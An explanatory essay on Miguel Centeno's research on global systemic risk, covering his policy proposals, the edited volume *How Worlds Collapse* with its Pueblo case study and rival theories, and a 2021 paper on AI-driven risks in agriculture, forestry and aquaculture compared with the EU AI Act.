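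More recent work focuses more on slow change. In *Global Systemic Stresses*, Lawrence, Shipman and Collins (2025) distinguish stresses that build over years from the triggers that set off a crisis. This distinction accounts for climate change more easily than Centeno's early framework does, because warming can weaken harvests and budgets for decades before a particular drought does the visible damage.

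Researchers on global catastrophic risk, who study threats such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI, have also begun to use the idea of global systemic risk. They have usually studied each threat separately, but Arnscheidt and colleagues (2025) argue that the threats arise within one connected global system, and cite Centeno's 2015 article when they describe that system. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge also criticises research on systemic risk for rarely considering the worst outcomes. This criticism applies less to Centeno than to most, given the early lecture on superintelligence and his group's later book on collapse.

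### What he would do about it

Centeno does not want to undo globalization, and in the proposal he and his colleagues doubt that anyone could. They ask whether governments should focus on recovering faster from failures or on setting rules that make dangerous interactions less likely.

He sees drawbacks in all the usual tools. Better warning systems help only up to a point, and regulations can have unintended effects. Backup equipment is expensive and may encourage people to take more risks. Emergency measures such as quarantines are hard to carry out and raise ethical problems. In 2014 he suggested that the answer might be to improve the system as a whole, since food, finance and other systems have become too entangled to fix separately. That follows from his theory but gives a finance minister or a port authority little to act on.

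His 2022 slides are a bit more specific. He contrasts "walls" with "reserves", by which he presumably means keeping shocks out versus holding enough in stock to survive them. He also cites Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who showed that communities can manage shared resources through their own rules, and stresses trust and reciprocity backed by enforcement. Ostrom's best-known cases were fisheries, forests and irrigation systems whose users could watch each other. It is much less clear who would monitor thousands of banks or suppliers in different countries.

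His fullest political answer is the essay *Can Democracies Handle Systemic Risks* (2020), which he wrote for the Social Science Research Council early in the pandemic. He discusses in turn the civil, political and social rights that the sociologist T. H. Marshall distinguished. He argues that social rights, such as health care, help a country survive a crisis because people who go untreated endanger everyone. He points out that countries with strong welfare states had coped better with Covid-19 by early May 2020, and credits public health capacity for low death rates in Germany and Taiwan. That was very early evidence, and Germany's deaths rose steeply the following winter.

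Centeno thinks elections and a free press are compatible with crisis management, and China's early handling of the virus showed the danger of restricting information. The conflict is over civil rights, because a bank panic may require limits on withdrawals, a shortage may require rationing, and an epidemic may require quarantine. He says the people protesting against such measures at the time were right to challenge the government's power to restrict their freedom. He would allow restrictions if the government applies the same standards to everyone and decides on them openly, which he thinks democracies do better than dictatorships. He also defends the division of powers, because a slow argument among several institutions may prevent a disastrous mistake by one leader.

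He raises, but does not solve, the remaining problem that people may fall ill when a neighboring country loosens its quarantine, though they have no vote on that decision.

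## What has his group's research said about societal collapse and artificial intelligence?

A global society has never collapsed, so Centeno's risk group looked for evidence in smaller ones. He and three other members of the group, Peter Callahan, Paul Larcey and Thayer Patterson, edited *How Worlds Collapse* (2023). In 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, the four also co-wrote a paper on artificial intelligence in farming, forestry and fish farming, with Victor Galaz, deputy director of the Stockholm Resilience Centre, as lead author.

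### What counts as a collapse

The book has 20 chapters, on subjects from the Bronze Age Mediterranean to bee colonies and nuclear weapons. In Drumm's *SPIA Researchers Co-Edit Book With Contributions From Global Scholars*, Centeno says he had always been fascinated by post-apocalyptic films and wanted to study the subject systematically. He describes a collapse as the parts of a society ceasing to communicate with each other, with some links failing while others hold, and he doesn't think it looks much like the films. John Haldon, a Princeton historian who wrote the chapter on Byzantium, points out that Rome's collapse took 250 years, or seven to eight generations.

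The editors, Centeno, Callahan and colleagues, set out their own theory in the opening chapter, *Globalization and Fragility*. They treat a complex society as a system made of other systems, such as finance, farming, water, energy and transport, each of which adds complexity and fragility. If a canal silts up, for example, the harvest shrinks, tax revenue falls, and the government can no longer afford to dredge the canal, so the next harvest is worse. The government could break this loop if it had stored grain, or if people trusted it enough to dig unpaid. Centeno strongly emphasizes that trust. He told Drumm that material shortages alone don't explain which societies survive, and that a society has a much better chance if people don't question its basic shared understandings.

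### The Pueblo farmers

One chapter of *How Worlds Collapse* covers seven centuries of Pueblo history in the uplands around the point where Utah, Colorado, Arizona and New Mexico meet. Pueblo farmers grew maize, mostly without irrigation, and by the 1200s it supplied up to 90 percent of their calories. Tree rings show when they cut their building timber, so archaeologists can follow construction almost year by year. Building boomed four times as people gathered in villages, and the booms ended around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. More of the skeletons from around the last three dates show violent injuries.

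Each boom ended around the time cold or drought shrank the area where maize would grow. But a similarly bad spell around 1100 did little lasting damage. The three archaeologists who wrote the chapter think the villages had become more fragile by the time a crisis came, and they have a way to measure that fragility.

After a bad harvest, a fragile society takes longer than a healthy one to return to its usual rate of building. In the simplest model, a fixed share of any disturbance carries over into the next year. If that share is 0.5, 3 percent of the disturbance remains after five years, but if it is 0.9, 59 percent remains. The ecologist Marten Scheffer, working with the same archaeologists, estimated the share from the tree-cutting dates and found that it rose before the crises of 700, 890 and 1145.

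The archaeologists suspect that growing inequality was largely responsible. The families that founded a village held the best land, and later arrivals got worse land. Firewood and game ran short nearby, and people had to walk farther to their fields. When the harvest failed, leaders lost legitimacy and people left. This fits well with what Centeno says about trust, but it is still a conjecture, because the tree rings used to track building don't show what people thought.

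Links between villages may have slowed the build-up of fragility. From about 1030 to 1140, a regional system centered on Chaco Canyon in New Mexico spread across much of the area. Fragility took 245 years to build up in the period that includes Chaco, compared with 183 and 166 years in the two periods before it. The Chaco system may have let people move food to where it was needed, though this is unconfirmed. If it did, connections made these villages safer for several generations, which complicates the editors' view that each layer of complexity adds fragility.

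Around 1245 more than 25,000 people lived in one part of the Mesa Verde region, but by 1285 no farmers were left anywhere in the northern Southwest. The tree rings show no loss of resilience before this last crisis, unlike the earlier ones. The archaeologists therefore mainly blame outside causes, especially the climate and possibly the arrival of hunter-gatherers with more powerful bows.

The most complete abandonment in the region's history probably doesn't count as a systemic collapse under Centeno's 2022 test, which requires a mainly internal cause. The earlier crises don't fit easily either, since people built new villages within a century or so.

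The Pueblo peoples also survived. Many families moved south, especially to the Rio Grande, where farmers managed water more carefully and built towns about ten times the size of the largest old villages. Bad harvests no longer led to violence there, although life expectancy and birth rates fell.

### Tainter and other rivals

Joseph Tainter, probably the best-known theorist of collapse, also contributed to the book. In *How Scholars Explain Collapse*, he sorts more than 3,000 years of explanations into ten types. He complains that the largest share of them leave out human decisions and treat collapse as bad luck. He also complains that explanations come into fashion with the issues of the day, which is a useful warning for readers of a book with chapters on climate change, inequality and the "2020 American crisis".

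Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, gives Tainter's definition of collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. Tainter uses "complexity" to mean things like social ranks, specialized jobs and central control. Unlike Tainter, Centeno does not require collapse to be rapid.

They also disagree about the cause. In a text on the website of the Schumacher Center for a New Economics, Tainter argues that societies get less from each further investment in complexity. Suppose a kingdom hires 100 officials, who eat 100 tonnes of grain a year and organize irrigation that adds 1,000 tonnes to the harvest. The next 100 add 300 tonnes and the third 100 add only 50. The third group eats more grain than it adds, so the kingdom has less to spare when a drought comes.

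Tainter thinks complexity is dangerous because it comes to require more resources than a society can supply, while Centeno and his co-editors worry that it lets failures spread. A society could have enough resources to maintain all its institutions and still fall to a cascade of failures, or it could slowly run out of resources without one. In principle, historians could distinguish the two kinds of collapse by checking whether maintaining the society had taken more resources over decades or whether one system had brought down the next. The Pueblo case gives Tainter some support, since longer walks to the fields and scarcer firewood meant people had to work harder for the same food and fuel.

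Luke Kemp, another contributor, blames collapse on inequality and rulers who extract too much. His later book, *Goliath's Curse*, attributes the breakdown of societies throughout history to out-of-control oligarchy, according to Publishers Weekly's review. He also asks who loses from a collapse. *The people's history of collapse*, a post about the book on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the fall of an empire could free its slaves and leave many poor people better off. But a region that grew one crop and traded for everything else, as much of the world now does, would suffer badly when long-distance trade ended.

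In his chapter, Anders Sandberg asks whether societies become more likely to collapse as they get older. If a society had a constant 0.5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 61 percent chance of surviving the next century, whether it was new or 300 years old. The Pueblo tree rings suggest that the risk rose with age, at least for the first three booms.

### What past collapses can say about a global one

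Centeno lists some features that failed societies tend to share, including divided elites, high inequality, doubts about legitimacy and overuse of the environment. But he told Drumm that the book cannot answer "the real question", which is why some societies with all these problems don't collapse. This is a serious limitation, because if nine in ten collapsed societies were highly unequal but so were eight in ten survivors, inequality would barely help predict a collapse. The editors did include some survivors, such as Byzantium and besieged Leningrad, which is better than studying only failures. Haldon would go further; the University of St Andrews' *Demystifying Collapse* describes him as wanting to rethink the word "collapse" and to study what makes some societies more resilient than others.

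Scale is a bigger obstacle. Davies (2024), in *From Regions to the World*, points out that severe crises used to be confined to particular regions. The Pueblo farmers could walk to the Rio Grande, but in a global collapse people would have no unaffected place to go. But modern societies can also ship grain across an ocean and forecast a drought, so they may withstand shocks that would have emptied Mesa Verde. Past cases seem most useful for showing how a society loses its ability to recover, but they can't establish the odds of a worldwide collapse.

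Independent reviews of the book are hard to find, but the publisher's page has praise from three scholars. The astronomer Martin Rees says the topic has received far less systematic attention than it deserves, Scheffer calls the book a "treasure trove" for people looking for patterns, and the archaeologist Guy Middleton calls it a "must-read". Publishers choose such endorsements to sell books, and two of these scholars have ties to contributors. Scheffer led the tree-ring study behind the Pueblo chapter, and Rees belongs to the same Cambridge center as Kemp.

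### The 2021 paper on AI

In *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (2021), Galaz, Centeno and colleagues ask what could go wrong as people use AI to manage farms, forests and fisheries. Centeno is the second of 15 authors, who also include Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. The paper grew out of two workshops in 2019, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Increased use of AI can create new sustainability risks* (2021).

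The same team's earlier discussion paper, *Machine intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (2021), gives more of the data. The team found 339 companies selling sensors, robots or AI analysis for farming, forestry or aquaculture, so not all were strictly AI companies. Only 14 percent had made their data policies public.

Baum's summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, *Artificial Intelligence, Systemic Risks, and Sustainability*, puts total investment between 2007 and 2020 at $8.5 billion, mostly in agriculture. The United States had the most companies, but China had invested almost 3.5 times as much, so the American total was at most about $1.9 billion. The real sums may well be higher, because the discussion paper had funding data for only 177 of the companies.

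The team also counted keywords in 186 statements of principles for responsible AI. Words about climate and the environment came up far less often than words like transparency, bias and accountability. The counts reflect what the drafters were thinking about but don't measure how well the principles would protect anyone. Galaz and his co-authors concede that many of the existing principles on bias and transparency would apply to farming too.

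The discussion paper names five risks: biased algorithms, unequal access, cascading failures, efficiency gains that reduce resilience, and misinformation. The journal version omits misinformation. The evidence for that risk was thin, mainly early reports of automated accounts that attacked Greta Thunberg and spread conspiracy theories about the 2019 Australian bushfires. In hindsight the omission was unlucky, because chatbots soon made convincing text almost free to produce.

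### One network of farms

The four risks are easiest to follow in a single example. Suppose 100 farms in one region, a few large and most small, can buy advice on planting and fertilizer from the same company. Sensors in the fields send data to the company's computers, and a model generates advice for each farmer.

If the company trained its model on large farms with plenty of data, the advice may be wrong for small ones. Galaz and colleagues call this "transfer context bias" and cite forest and carbon models built in Australia that led to controversy in Indonesia. Farmers can also misuse good information. Many with precision equipment put extra nitrogen on the poorest parts of their fields, hoping to raise yields, when they should use less.

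Many of the small farms may be unable to join. A system that costs $10,000 a year comes to $10 a hectare on a 1,000-hectare farm and $1,000 a hectare on a ten-hectare farm. Farms that do join could become dependent on a supplier that knows their business better than they do and can charge them accordingly. Cost still seems to be a problem in fish farming, where Rethink Priorities' *How AI is affecting farmed aquatic animals* links a gap in adoption to the high cost of AI for smaller producers.

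Cascading failure is the risk closest to Centeno's earlier work. Suppose 100 farms each had their own adviser, with a 5 percent chance each year of ruining the crop. About five farms would fail in a typical year, and almost never more than 15. If all 100 farms follow one model with the same chance of error, the average loss is still five farms a year, but about one year in 20 every farm fails at once and the region runs short of food. Galaz and colleagues stress that such failures can spread through a supply chain even if people manage each part properly, which makes them normal accidents in Perrow's sense.

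An attacker could do the same damage on purpose. The Stockholm Resilience Centre gives the example of cyberattacks that shut down many American meat plants in 2021. That case shows the danger of connecting food production to computer networks, but it provides little evidence about AI in particular.

The fourth risk would remain even if the software worked perfectly. A model that maximizes the yield of one crop gives farmers a reason to plant more of it and to clear the hedges and wild plants around it. Pollinators and the natural enemies of pests then decline, so a new pest or a drought does more harm. Since large farms gain most from automation, the technology could also speed up the shift to bigger, more uniform fields. Local farmers' knowledge, built up over generations, could disappear.

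Galaz and colleagues call many of these risks "tentative" and hard to quantify. They have evidence for separate steps, such as the long-term harm from farming a single crop, but no case of AI causing a failure that spread through a food supply.

### What the paper leaves out

The AI in the discussion paper predicts harvests, finds patterns in satellite images and steers farm machines. The paper therefore reflects concerns from just before general-purpose models, which can now write software and work for hours as agents. In its examples, the harm comes from poor data, misplaced trust, attackers and fragile connections. It doesn't discuss AI systems escaping human control or the worry about superintelligence in Nick Bostrom's 2013 lecture.

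The argument about shared models holds up better today, since many businesses now rely on a handful of AI companies. *AI and Systemic Risk* (2025), a column by advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board that Naked Capitalism republished, discusses the related question of how AI's properties interact with existing sources of financial instability.

Galaz and colleagues also criticize proposed rules for AI for dealing mostly with individual risks, such as a product that harms its buyer, and neglecting those that arise between systems. Three years later, the European Union's AI Act made "systemic risk" a legal term, but used it to mean serious harm that the most capable general-purpose models could do to public health, safety, rights or society across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer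 must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The EU's code of practice for these developers specifically includes loss of human control among these risks.

Under the Act, a systemic risk comes from one powerful model, while for Centeno and his co-authors it comes from the connections between many systems. The 100 farms could all depend on a modest program that falls far below the EU's threshold, and their shared failure would still be systemic in Centeno's sense. A model that could help one person make a biological weapon would pose a systemic risk under the Act even if no network failed. The two meanings overlap, because the Act refers to harm that can spread widely through the companies that build on a model. But the Act imposes duties on each developer separately, so it only partly answers the complaint.

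### Since 2021

Centeno seems to have published little or nothing of his own about the AI models released since 2022, though he may have discussed them in classes and talks. The 2021 paper is weak evidence of his personal views because he was one of 15 coauthors and Galaz led the work.

It is unclear whether the risk group's contracted book with Cambridge University Press, *Global Systemic Risk*, has come out. Centeno is due to speak at Princeton on December 10, 2026, with the political scientist John Ikenberry and Zia Mian, who co-wrote the nuclear weapons chapter in *How Worlds Collapse*. Their panel, "Global (Dis)Order and Risk: Old and New Challenges", is part of the Princeton Institute for International & Regional Studies' *Global Existential Challenges Seminar Series*. The announcement does not mention AI.
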